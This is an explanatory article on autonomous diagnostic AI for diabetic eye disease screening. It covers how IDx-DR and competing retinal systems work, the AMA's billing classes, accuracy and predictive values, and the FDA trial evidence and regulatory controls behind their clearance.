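# Diagnostic AI cleared to work without clinician review

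## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI to work without clinician review?

Autonomous diagnostic AI is software whose results doctors and patients act on without a clinician interpreting the underlying image or data. The first such product on the US market was IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in April 2018. Other retinal systems have followed, and in Europe some manufacturers now hold certificates for software that reports normal chest X-rays and screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

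In a typical visit, a person with diabetes comes to a primary care office for a routine appointment, and a staff member who may never have worked in eye care takes two colour photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the patch of retina responsible for sharp central vision. The photographs go over the internet to a server, where software checks their quality and analyses them. No clinician looks at them, and the patient gets the result before going home. There are two possible results, according to the FDA's description in the trade magazine Retinal Physician: either the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye care professional, or the test is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the staff repeat the test or refer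 the patient anyway.

### The disease and the missed eye exam

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the capillaries of the retina. The capillaries develop small bulges in their walls, leak and bleed, and fluid can swell the macula. In their review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) say that one third of people with diabetes have the condition and describe it as a cause of blindness in people of working age.

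Diabetic retinopathy can become advanced before the patient notices anything. IDx, the company behind IDx-DR, ran its main trial on people with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of eye disease and no symptoms that would have sent them to an eye doctor. Of the 819 people the researchers could fully assess, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary. The company had sought out some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, so an ordinary clinic would find a smaller share.

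"More than mild" here means level 35 or above on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, a standard grading of retinopathy, or diabetic swelling of the macula at any level. Patients with either need to see an eye specialist, while the rest need another exam in a year because the disease progresses.

Hanhart and colleagues cite an estimate that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss from the disease. That figure can hold only where people who test positive go on to get treatment. Many patients are never screened, which Hanhart and colleagues attribute to a shortage of ophthalmologists, patients who do not attend and physicians who do not refer. When the FDA announced its decision in 2018, Malvina Eydelman, who directed its division for ophthalmic devices, said that about half of people with diabetes did not see their eye doctor every year. A camera in the primary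 care office lets people get screened at an appointment they already keep.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People use "autonomous" to mean at least three things: that nobody interprets the image, that nobody approves the result before it takes effect, or that nobody is involved at all. The first can be true without the second, since a doctor could sign off every report from a program without opening an image.

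The retinal systems give a screening decision without needing a clinician to interpret the image or the result as well, so offices with no eye specialist can use them. The FDA stressed this novelty in its announcement.

These systems also work without an approver. The FDA's warnings for IDx-DR include the instruction that physicians "should review IDx-DR results and advise patients of recommended referrals", but the physician reviews a finished result in order to tell the patient about it and arrange the next step. A family doctor with no training in reading retinal photographs cannot independently confirm the finding, and the procedure does not hold the result back until the doctor agrees with it. The doctor can still send a patient to an eye specialist despite a negative result.

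Every retinal system still involves people. IDx-DR is a prescription device, so a health care provider has to order the test. A person operates the camera. An eye specialist examines the patients the software flags and decides whether they have the disease and what to do about it. Hanhart and colleagues therefore describe the software as identifying people who need referral rather than giving a final diagnosis.

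But the specialist's examination protects only patients who test positive. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that 85 to 90% of the people screened may test negative, and they never see the retinal specialist. If the software raises a false alarm, a specialist will find the mistake within weeks or months. If it misses disease, the patient is told that all is well and isn't checked again for a year, or longer if they skip the next test. A patient who tests negative may also have a different eye disease. IDx-DR does not detect glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk, and the FDA warns them to have an eye care provider check for it separately.

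### The billing classes

American doctors bill for their work using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Because the codes have to reflect who does the work, the AMA has had to decide what counts as autonomous. Its taxonomy, set out in *CPT Appendix S* and last revised in May 2026, has three classes.

*Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data but derives no score, index or classification from them and draws no conclusion. A physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the output and write the report. *Augmentative* software produces a new quantity or category, such as a risk score, which must be more than a sum or an average of its inputs, but it gives no independent interpretation. *Autonomous* software derives such quantities or categories and interprets them without a professional taking part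 at the time.

The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the edition before the revision, gives an example of each class. An algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram is assistive, and one that estimates blood flow through the coronary arteries without surgery is augmentative. The autonomous example is retinal imaging, under code 92229, the only one of the three for which the AMA doesn't require a physician's interpretation and report. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants and reviewers had asked for a clearer line between assistive and augmentative. For most purposes outside billing, the difference matters little, because in both classes a clinician considers the output before deciding, and both are commonly called "assistive AI".

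Within the autonomous class the AMA distinguishes three levels by what happens after the software has reached its conclusion:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a professional must use judgment to carry out the recommendation or reject it.
- At Level II the software is about to act, and has to give the professional a reasonable chance to stop it, for example through an alert.
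- At Level III the software starts the treatment or other action itself and continues unless a professional steps in.

A retinal system that recommends a referral and leaves the office to arrange it fits Level I best. The systems now reading retinas are therefore at the lowest level of the autonomous class, the most independent of the AMA's three classes. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Richard Frank, a physician who helped lead the group that wrote the taxonomy, expects autonomous devices to remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". This is true of the referral but much less true of the finding, which the physician at a Level I retinal screening normally has to accept as given.

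### Measuring accuracy

If no clinician checks the image, the software's accuracy matters a great deal, and a single percentage is not enough to describe it. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the software's results with a *reference standard*, an independent expert diagnosis of the same patients. In the IDx-DR trial, experienced readers at a specialist centre graded a separate, more detailed set of images without seeing the software's output.

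*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. In the trial, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, and IDx-DR's was 89.5%. Suppose a clinic uses software with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

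| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flags | 87 | 90 | 177 |
| Software clears | 13 | 810 | 823 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A patient who has just received a result wants to know the chance that it is right, which is called the *predictive value*. Of the 177 people flagged, 87 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 49%, and about half of the patients the software refers don't have the disease. Of the 823 people cleared, 810 don't have the disease, so the negative predictive value is a little over 98%. The other 13 have a disease that needs a specialist but go home for a year without a referral.

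Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, even when the software stays the same. At the trial's prevalence of about 24%, the positive predictive value in this example would rise to 73%, and the negative predictive value would fall below 96%. Hanhart and colleagues report positive predictive values between 12 and 51% at the usual screening prevalence of 10 to 15%. The upper end agrees with the example, but the lower end is hard to reconcile with the accuracy measured in the trial, because a positive result that is right 12% of the time adds almost no information where 10% of patients have the disease. The lower values probably come from software, or from clinics, with far more false alarms than IDx-DR had in its trial.

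Sensitivity and specificity are also partly a matter of choice. Diagnostic software commonly gives each case a score and calls the case positive if the score is above a threshold, called the *operating point*. If the manufacturer in the example lowered the threshold, the software might flag 95 of the 100 people with the disease but clear only 720 of the 900 without it. Eight fewer patients would go home with missed disease, but 90 more would make a needless trip to a specialist. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a year's delay does and how many specialists are available, which engineering can't determine.

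These figures leave out patients for whom the software gives no result. *Imageability* is the share of patients whose images are good enough for a result, and it was 96.1% in the IDx-DR trial. A system could look very accurate by giving no result for every difficult eye, so imageability should be reported with the other two figures.

### The routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, generally have to meet only general controls, which include registering the producer and reporting adverse events. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA sets for a specific type of device, such as tests or label warnings. Class III devices carry the highest risk.

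A class III device needs *premarket approval*. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* ranks this as the most rigorous route because the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. For *510(k) clearance*, the manufacturer instead shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate.

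A new kind of device has no predicate, and the law puts it in class III by default, however modest its risks. Under the *De Novo* route, described in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency can instead place the device in class I or II if the controls for that class give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The agency then writes a classification for the new type, and later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate. IDx-DR took this route, which created the class II category "retinal diagnostic software device". The FDA's *TPLC*, a database that tracks devices over their lifetime, now lists five 510(k) clearances in that category: two each for Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) and AEYE Health, and one for Eyenuk.

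European law has no counterpart to the FDA's authorization. Germany's device regulator, BfArM, states in *Conformity assessment* that no authority approves medical devices in the European Economic Area. The manufacturer determines the risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III) from the product's intended purpose, declares that it meets the legal requirements and affixes the CE mark. For everything above the simplest class I products, a notified body, an organization designated by a national authority, must first examine the evidence and issue a certificate. The French regulator ANSM notes that since 2021 much medical software has fallen into class IIa or higher, depending on its impact. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the European Commission has proposed tying those classes more closely to clinical risk. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on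 simplifying the device regulations, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

A device's risk class does not determine whether a human must make the decision. The FDA also puts software that characterizes possible cancers on scans in class II, but eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* reserves diagnosis and treatment decisions for the clinician. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) moved two kinds of melanoma-detection device from class III to class II and limited the new category to aids for physicians trained in skin cancer.

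A common claim about AI would explain such differences: the more harm an error could do, the more likely a human is to review or approve each result before it takes effect. If that is right, software that can miss a blinding disease should be among the last to work without review.

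## How do the retinal systems reach a result?

IDx-DR has two main algorithms. One checks whether the photographs are good enough to use, and the other looks for diabetic damage in them. Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore, but FDA records still use the old name, and the latest version the FDA has cleared is IDx-DR v2.3, from June 2022. The fullest account of how the system works is in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the company's main trial.

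### Taking the photographs

The operators in the trial were staff at ten primary care practices who had never photographed an eye before. They had four hours of training in taking the pictures, improving poor ones and submitting them for analysis. Before the trial, each also had to record that they had successfully photographed ten people, according to Innolitics.

The camera, a desktop Topcon NW400, can usually photograph the retina without drops to widen the pupil. The attached computer prompts the operator to take the four photographs one at a time. Each covers 45 degrees of the retina and must be at least 1,000 pixels across. The analysis needs only the photographs, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's summary for that version. The software therefore has no information about the patient's age, blood sugar or symptoms.

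### The quality gate

The image-quality algorithm is a set of independent detectors that check whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. It returns a result within seconds. If it rejects the photographs, it shows whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator knows whether to aim the camera differently. Since v2.3, a green tick or a red cross has also appeared on each photograph.

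In the trial, the operator had three attempts. If all three failed, the patient got drops of tropicamide, which widens the pupil, and waited until both pupils were at least 5 mm across or 30 minutes had passed. The operator then had three more attempts. About a quarter of patients needed the drops, and most of them got a result on the next attempt. After six failures, the only output was "insufficient quality".

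This gate matters more because no clinician reads the photographs later. A human reader can see that a photograph is blurred, but the lesion detectors might find no haemorrhages in a photograph too dark to show any, just as they would find none in a healthy retina. Without the gate, bad photographs could easily produce negative results, and nobody corrects those errors for a year.

The gate also works while the patient is still in the room. In telemedicine programmes, distant clinicians read the photographs days or weeks later, and Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, point out that many photographs turn out to be unusable after the patient has left. (Several of the authors work for AEYE Health, which sells a competing system.)

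Patients who get no result differ systematically from those who do. In the IDx-DR study, nearly half of the people whom the researchers could not fully analyse had a lens that was cloudy or too difficult to grade, compared with a tenth of the rest. Ten of the 33 people for whom the software gave no result had more than mild retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* warns that a patient with no result even after the drops may have a cataract or vision-threatening retinopathy, and should see an eye care provider.

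A check of image quality can't be relied on to catch some mistakes, such as a sharp photograph filed under another patient's name. Digital Diagnostics makes the user responsible for labelling the files correctly.

### From lesions to a single result

Once the photographs pass, the diagnostic algorithm looks for the lesions that doctors associate with diabetic retinopathy. These include microaneurysms, small bulges in the capillary walls that are the earliest sign visible in an eye examination. The algorithm also looks for haemorrhages, which are spots of bleeding, and exudates, which are fatty deposits from leaking vessels.

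Each kind of lesion has its own detector. Most are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which visual patterns indicate a lesion. The microaneurysm detector uses a bank of filters at several scales. The developers trained and tested each network separately, using more than a million small patches from photographs of people with and without retinopathy. Another separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient, using a threshold fixed in advance. The office gets only this yes-or-no result and the matching advice, without a severity grade.

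Abràmoff and colleagues give two main arguments for building the system around lesions. Doctors have long used these lesions to diagnose retinopathy in patients of every ethnic group, so detectors for them should be less prone to racial bias. The detectors also overlap, so if a small disturbance in the image causes one to make an error, the result may not change. The trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race or ethnicity. That fits the first argument, but the trial didn't compare the system with one designed differently, so it can't show that the lesion detectors are the reason.

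In younger people, the inner surface of the retina often reflects a lot of light, which IDx-DR can mistake for exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably why it gave more false alarms in people under 65. Swelling of the macula is also hard to detect, because a flat photograph doesn't show thickness. IDx-DR depends on visible signs such as exudates, whereas the experts who set the trial's reference standard had stereoscopic pairs and cross-sectional scans.

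### Locked algorithms

A *locked* algorithm does not learn from the patients it processes. Its parameters and threshold stay fixed, so the same photographs should always produce the same result. For the trial, IDx hired an outside contractor to lock the software, hold the images and results in escrow, and do all the maintenance, so IDx could not adjust the software after seeing how well it was performing.

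The version of IDx-DR in the trial did not keep learning in the clinic, although the FDA defines this type of device as one that "incorporates an adaptive algorithm". If the software had changed itself after the trial, the trial would have measured the accuracy of an earlier version.

Results can still vary after the software is locked, because a second photograph of the same eye is a new input. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave 23 of them the same result every time and gave the other person one positive result and nine negative ones.

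The company can still release new versions. It gave the FDA a protocol that specifies how large a change requires a new 510(k) application, and it submitted one for v2.3, which replaced the image-quality algorithm. Digital Diagnostics tested v2.3 on the stored photographs from the original trial. v2.3 could analyse the first set of photographs for 552 of 850 people, compared with 533 for the old version, but the final set for only 809, compared with 819. The second comparison is slightly unfair to v2.3, because operators in the trial stopped once the old algorithm accepted their photographs and could not take more if v2.3 later rejected them.

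### The competing systems

The FDA has cleared more products of this type than the five clearances in its TPLC database suggest. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven, including an additional one for Eyenuk and one from July 2026 for a new competitor, iHealthScreen. These are the current versions, along with a handheld system from Digital Diagnostics that is not on the list:

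| System | Latest FDA clearance | Cameras | Photographs per eye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LumineticsCore (IDx-DR v2.3) | June 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 2 |
| EyeArt v2.2.0 | June 2023 | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 | 2 |
| AEYE-DS | April 2024 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora (handheld) | 1, or 2 with the NW400 |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | iCare DRSPlus | 2 |
| LumineticsGo | None listed | RetinaVue 700 (handheld) | 1 |

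The other systems follow much the same sequence as IDx-DR. Eyenuk's EyeArt differs most in what it reports. For each eye, it gives one result for more than mild retinopathy and another for vision-threatening retinopathy, which means severe disease, proliferative disease (in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina) or swelling of the macula. The second result could help an office decide which patients need an urgent appointment. The FDA (2023) describes the analysis as an ensemble of "clinically aligned" machine-learning algorithms, meaning that several models contribute to the result. That phrase doesn't specify whether each model detects a particular lesion, as in IDx-DR. The current version gives feedback on image quality while the operator takes the photographs, and the operator can save an unfinished visit and try again after dilating the pupils.

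AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. When the company tested it with a second photograph centred on the optic disc, the software detected disease in one more of the 57 people who had it but raised more false alarms, according to Innolitics. The instructions for the desktop camera allow one or two photographs per eye. In April 2024, the FDA also cleared the software for use with the handheld Optomed Aurora camera (FDA, 2024).

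The clearance covers only those two cameras, although Dvey-Aharon and colleagues call AEYE-DS "camera agnostic". The IDx-DR trial used dilating drops in primary care offices, although they argue that dilation makes IDx-DR impractical there because only eye care providers can give the drops. AEYE's own procedure also includes drops after three failed attempts. Its advantage is that patients needed them less often, about 12% of the time in its first trial. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues mention a "novel deep learning methodology" and describe the software's modules, but they give too little detail to compare the algorithm with IDx-DR's lesion detectors.

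iPredict-DR also uses deep learning, and its operators need at most half an hour of training, according to Innolitics. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, its report recommends a referral for that reason.

LumineticsGo, from Digital Diagnostics, uses a handheld camera, the RetinaVue 700. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, with operators who had two hours of training. The camera costs less than the desktop model and is easier to use, but its photographs have lower contrast and cover less of the retina. The company adapted the quality and lesion detectors to this camera and locked the software before the trial. According to the paper, the system was still awaiting FDA authorization.

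The trial showed that results depend heavily on the photograph. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. Expert graders using the same photographs missed those 14 and nine others. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the smaller area photographed, since lesions outside the picture can't be seen. But 12 of the 14 eyes had swelling of the macula with little or no other retinopathy, so many of the misses may have occurred because thickness is hard to see in a flat photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that the handheld system would still find more people with disease than the desktop one if it reached at least 7% more patients.

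### What the systems are not for

The FDA authorized IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The system is not designed to detect glaucoma or macular degeneration, although the trial included some people with signs of each. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the FDA said in 2018 that patients would still need complete eye examinations at ages 40 and 60.

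Digital Diagnostics also excludes several groups of patients, and each exclusion removes a harder question from the software's task:

- People with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct need an eye examination whatever the software finds. A negative result could delay it.
- Retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy, so advice to come back in 12 months could be dangerous.
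- People who already have a diagnosis of serious retinal disease need a doctor to follow how it changes. A yes-or-no result about today's photographs doesn't do that.
- Laser treatment, injections and surgery can change how the retina looks, and these patients should already be under a specialist's care.
- People who are hypersensitive to light, take drugs that make them so or have recently had photodynamic therapy should not have the photographs taken at all.

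AEYE's trials also left out people with narrow drainage angles at the front of the eye, in whom dilating drops can set off an attack of glaucoma.

The systems decide only whether a person with diabetes, but no symptoms or known retinopathy, has enough retinal damage to need a specialist now. The software receives just photographs and can't check whether someone meets these conditions, so office staff have to ask the patient.

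### One patient's visit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her family doctor about her blood pressure. She has missed her last two eye exams, and the practice has LumineticsCore. A medical assistant asks about her vision, her past eye problems and treatments, and her medicines. If she mentions floaters or an old laser treatment, she sees an eye care provider instead of having her retinas photographed.

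She mentions neither, so the assistant takes the four photographs. If the software accepts them, it soon gives a result. If the result is positive, she is referred to a specialist, who may find retinopathy that needs treatment, retinopathy that needs only closer monitoring, or that the result was a false alarm. If it is negative, the doctor tells her to repeat the test in 12 months and keep up her glaucoma checks. If her vision blurs in the meantime, she should see an eye care provider immediately and not rely on the negative result.

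If the software rejects the photographs, for example because one is off-centre, the assistant aims again and has two more attempts. If those fail too, the patient gets the drops and waits up to half an hour for her pupils to widen, and the assistant tries up to three more times. Photographs that pass now lead to the same two results as before. If none pass, the screen shows "exam completed", but the report contains no finding about her retina. She may have a cataract, serious retinopathy or eyes that are hard to photograph, and the doctor refers her to an eye care provider to find out which.

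## What evidence did the FDA require before it let software decide alone?

The FDA authorized IDx-DR based mainly on one clinical trial. IDx paid for the trial, and a contract research company managed it at ten primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the researchers took advice from the FDA on the design, endpoints and statistical tests, so IDx knew beforehand what results the agency wanted.

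The researchers compared the software's result for each patient with expert graders' judgment. They had no control group and did not follow patients afterwards to find out whether the test had saved anyone's sight.

The trial enrolled 900 people with a median age of 59, and 93% of them had type 2 diabetes. Each participant had two sets of images taken during the same visit. First, a member of the practice's staff photographed their eyes and ran the software. Then a certified ophthalmic photographer, who did not know the software's result, dilated their pupils and took more detailed images with a different camera.

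### The reference standard

The detailed images went to a reading center at the University of Wisconsin that grades retinal images for clinical trials. For each eye, the center received cross-sectional scans from optical coherence tomography (OCT) and four pairs of stereoscopic photographs, which show depth. The photographs covered more than twice the area that the software had analysed. Three readers graded them, and the majority determined the final grade.

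This was a much harder test than comparing the software with experts who look at the same photographs. In an earlier laboratory study of that kind, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had 97% sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in the trial because the graders had better images, the operators were beginners, and the patients were closer to those in an ordinary clinic.

The later trial of LumineticsGo, the handheld system from the same company, isolates the effect of the reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software's sensitivity was 97.3% when experts graded the same handheld photographs it had analysed, but 79.6% when they graded the detailed images. The software's results were the same in both comparisons. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a much higher sensitivity for the same product by choosing the easier standard.

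Even stereoscopic photographs can miss swelling at the centre of the macula. In the IDx-DR trial, OCT showed this swelling in 19 people, but the graders had recognised only six of them from the photographs. The trial's main results use the photographs alone. Adding the cases that only OCT revealed lowers the software's sensitivity slightly, to 85.9%.

### The goals and the results

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. These floors were lower than the goals of 85% and 82.5%, which IDx did not have to prove the software could reach. The statisticians tested each measure with a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The lower end of each interval had to be above the floor for that measure.

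| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Goal | Floor to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The software passed on both measures, and it gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading center could grade. The interval for specificity is entirely above the goal, but the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

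The percentages in the table come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw figures of 87.4% for sensitivity (173 of 198 people) and 89.5% for specificity (556 of 621). The model adjusts specificity for the way IDx recruited some of the patients.

The software missed 25 people, but it flagged everyone at level 43 or above on the ETDRS scale, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. It also flagged all but one of the 29 people whose photographs showed significant swelling of the macula. The other 24 people it missed must therefore have had level 35 disease, the lowest level that counts as more than mild.

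The software flagged 37 of the 38 people with vision-threatening disease. It flagged 47 of 51 when the count included people with swelling that only OCT revealed. Both groups are small, and the confidence interval for the first result runs from 86% to nearly 100%.

Level 35 disease can cause harm. In the LumineticsGo paper, Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that, without treatment, people at level 35 or above have an 18.5% risk of proliferative retinopathy within three years, compared with at most 1.8% for people at lower levels. The risk at level 35 itself is probably lower than 18.5%, because that figure includes people with more severe disease.

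### Enrichment and missing results

Partway through the trial, IDx began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar because it needed enough people with retinopathy to measure sensitivity. The statistician decided when to start this *enrichment* without seeing the software's results or the reading center's grades. Enrichment brought in 319 of the 819 people in the final analysis. About 32% of those 319 had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the other 500. Abràmoff and colleagues nevertheless call the sample representative.

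Enrichment can also make software look more sensitive than it is, since people with worse diabetes may have more advanced retinopathy, which is easier to detect. The FDA's summary, as copied by Innolitics, describes the 87.2% sensitivity as corrected for enrichment. But Abràmoff and colleagues say they planned no such correction, because enrichment was meant to include more severe cases. They checked whether sensitivity depended on blood sugar and found no significant effect, which makes a large distortion less likely.

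The main results leave out another 81 people who enrolled. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no complete grade from the reading center, and the software gave no result for 33. Leaving patients out could hide errors, so the researchers calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 people without a grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7 to 84.2%. The estimate is below the goal of 85%, but the whole interval is above the floor of 75%. The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes the calculation as using 35 ungraded people who all have the disease.

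The worst case excludes the 33 people without a software result. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, and counting those ten as missed would make the sensitivity 173 of 208, or 83%. This is probably too harsh, because patients without a result should be referred anyway.

### The results for 1,000 patients

The trial's sensitivity and specificity can be converted into predictive values for a clinic where the disease is less common. The positive predictive value is:

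(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 12% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, 120 of every 1,000 have the disease. The software finds about 105 of them and misses 15. Of the 880 others, it clears 798 and wrongly flags 82. A positive result is therefore right for 105 of 187 people, or about 56% of the time, and a negative result is right for 798 of 813, or about 98%.

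A doctor who relied on the trial's own figure of 73% for positive results would put too much trust in them.

A negative result lowers a patient's chance of having the disease from 12% to just under 2%. This comparison is more useful than the 98% alone, which sounds more impressive than it is because 88% of the patients tested don't have the disease.

Real data give similar values. In AEYE Health's first trial, which had no enrichment, the prevalence was 12.3%. The software's positive results were right 60% of the time and its negative results 99%, according to Innolitics.

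### The De Novo decision

IDx applied for De Novo authorization on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April. Innolitics reproduces the agency's reasoning for putting the device in class II.

The FDA expected more people with diabetes to get screened and some of them to get treatment that would save their sight. It considered the camera almost harmless and saw little danger in a false alarm. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes are supposed to have every year anyway.

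The agency regarded missed disease as the main danger. It gave several reasons for accepting it:

- The software was accurate enough to make a miss unlikely.
- Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening would be another chance to find it.
- Patients should still see an eye doctor about other conditions, and the doctor might notice the retinopathy.

The argument about slow progression fits the trial, in which almost all of the missed cases were at the lowest level that needs referral. But it depends on the patient coming back for the next test. The argument about other eye appointments is weaker, because IDx-DR is most useful to people who skip their eye exams, and they are the least likely to have a doctor who catches the software's mistake.

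The FDA required the software's documentation to meet the requirements for a "major level of concern", a category for software whose failure could seriously injure a patient, for example through wrong or delayed information. It still judged that testing, training and warnings could control this risk without a clinician reading the photographs.

The FDA did not require IDx to show that its software was as good as a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of the people with disease, judged by the same grading scale as in the IDx trial. Those studies had different patients from the trial, so they allow only a rough comparison.

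### The special controls

The FDA wrote the special controls into the regulation for the new device type, 21 CFR 886.1100. It identified three risks: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to supply good enough images. The agency's summary links each of the six controls to one or more of these risks.

1. *Software documentation and testing.* The manufacturer must analyse what could go wrong and test the software against it. The documents have to describe the algorithms, the effect of the camera hardware and the minimum image specifications. They must also explain how the manufacturer will deal with security flaws and prevent a failing component from producing a wrong report. This control addresses false positives and false negatives.
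2. *Clinical performance data.* The manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. It must also measure how much the results vary between operators and cameras. It can't treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. Two eyes in the same person tend to have similar disease, and counting them as two separate patients would make the results look more certain than they are. This control also addresses false positives and false negatives.
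3. *Training.* The manufacturer must teach operators how to take and process good images, which addresses operator failure.
4. *Human factors testing.* The manufacturer must test whether the training works, which also addresses operator failure. IDx's target was for newly trained staff to get usable photographs from at least 80% of patients, and in the trial they managed 96%.
5. *A protocol for changes.* The manufacturer must define in advance how large a change to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness. This addresses the risk that an update will cause new false positives or false negatives.
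6. *Labelling.* The manufacturer must explain how to take good images, what the output means and how the device performed in testing. It must warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis, that patients need follow-up care, and that the device neither treats the disease nor screens for others. This addresses false negatives and operator failure.

The trial shows why the warning about other diseases is necessary. Eleven participants had an enlarged cup in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. IDx-DR flagged only five of them, all for diabetic retinopathy.

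The special controls don't set a minimum accuracy or require a manufacturer to show that patients keep their sight. They also don't require it to measure accuracy again once clinics are using the product. The numerical goals are in each trial's plan and have varied. For LumineticsGo, Digital Diagnostics used thresholds of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, which Abràmoff and colleagues say came from an FDA-led consultation of international experts.

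### EyeArt

The FDA received Eyenuk's application for EyeArt in March 2020 and cleared it on 3 August, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. IDx-DR was then the only other product in the category.

Healio's *FDA clears EyeArt AI system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) reports that the clearance relied on a trial with 380 patients at seven primary care sites and 275 at four ophthalmology sites. The same reading center in Wisconsin supplied the reference standard. EyeArt had 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for more than mild retinopathy, and 92% sensitivity and 94% specificity for vision-threatening retinopathy.

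These figures come from the part of the trial in which sites enrolled patients in sequence, before Eyenuk allowed enrichment, according to Eyewire's *Eyenuk Announces FDA Clearance for EyeArt Autonomous AI System*. According to Innolitics, sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy ranged from 92.9 to 100% across all the trial's groups, and specificity from 85.2 to 92.0%. EyeArt's percentages may not be directly comparable with IDx-DR's, because EyeArt gives a result for each eye and IDx-DR's percentages are calculated per patient.

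Patients at ophthalmology sites may also differ from those who would use the software in primary care. In the LumineticsGo paper, Abràmoff and colleagues criticise trials of other autonomous systems for including people already in care for diabetic eye disease, which they argue favours the kinds of retinopathy that clinicians easily recognise. They are describing competitors and do not name the trials, but the concern is reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the EyeArt study as covering 15 sites, including specialist retina practices. Healio's figures for the clearance cover only the 11 primary care and ophthalmology sites.

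The FDA cleared EyeArt for a slightly wider group of patients than IDx-DR. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*, EyeArt is for adults never diagnosed with *more than mild* retinopathy, so people with known mild disease are eligible. IDx-DR is only for people never diagnosed with retinopathy.

The 2020 clearance covered two Canon cameras. To add the Topcon NW400, Eyenuk ran another study with 246 people. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* gives a sensitivity of 95.9% with the Canon cameras and 94.4% with the Topcon. Specificity was 86.4% and 91.1%, respectively.

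### AEYE-DS

AEYE Health ran three studies of its software and used them to obtain two FDA clearances, in November 2022 and April 2024. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published the results together in August 2026.

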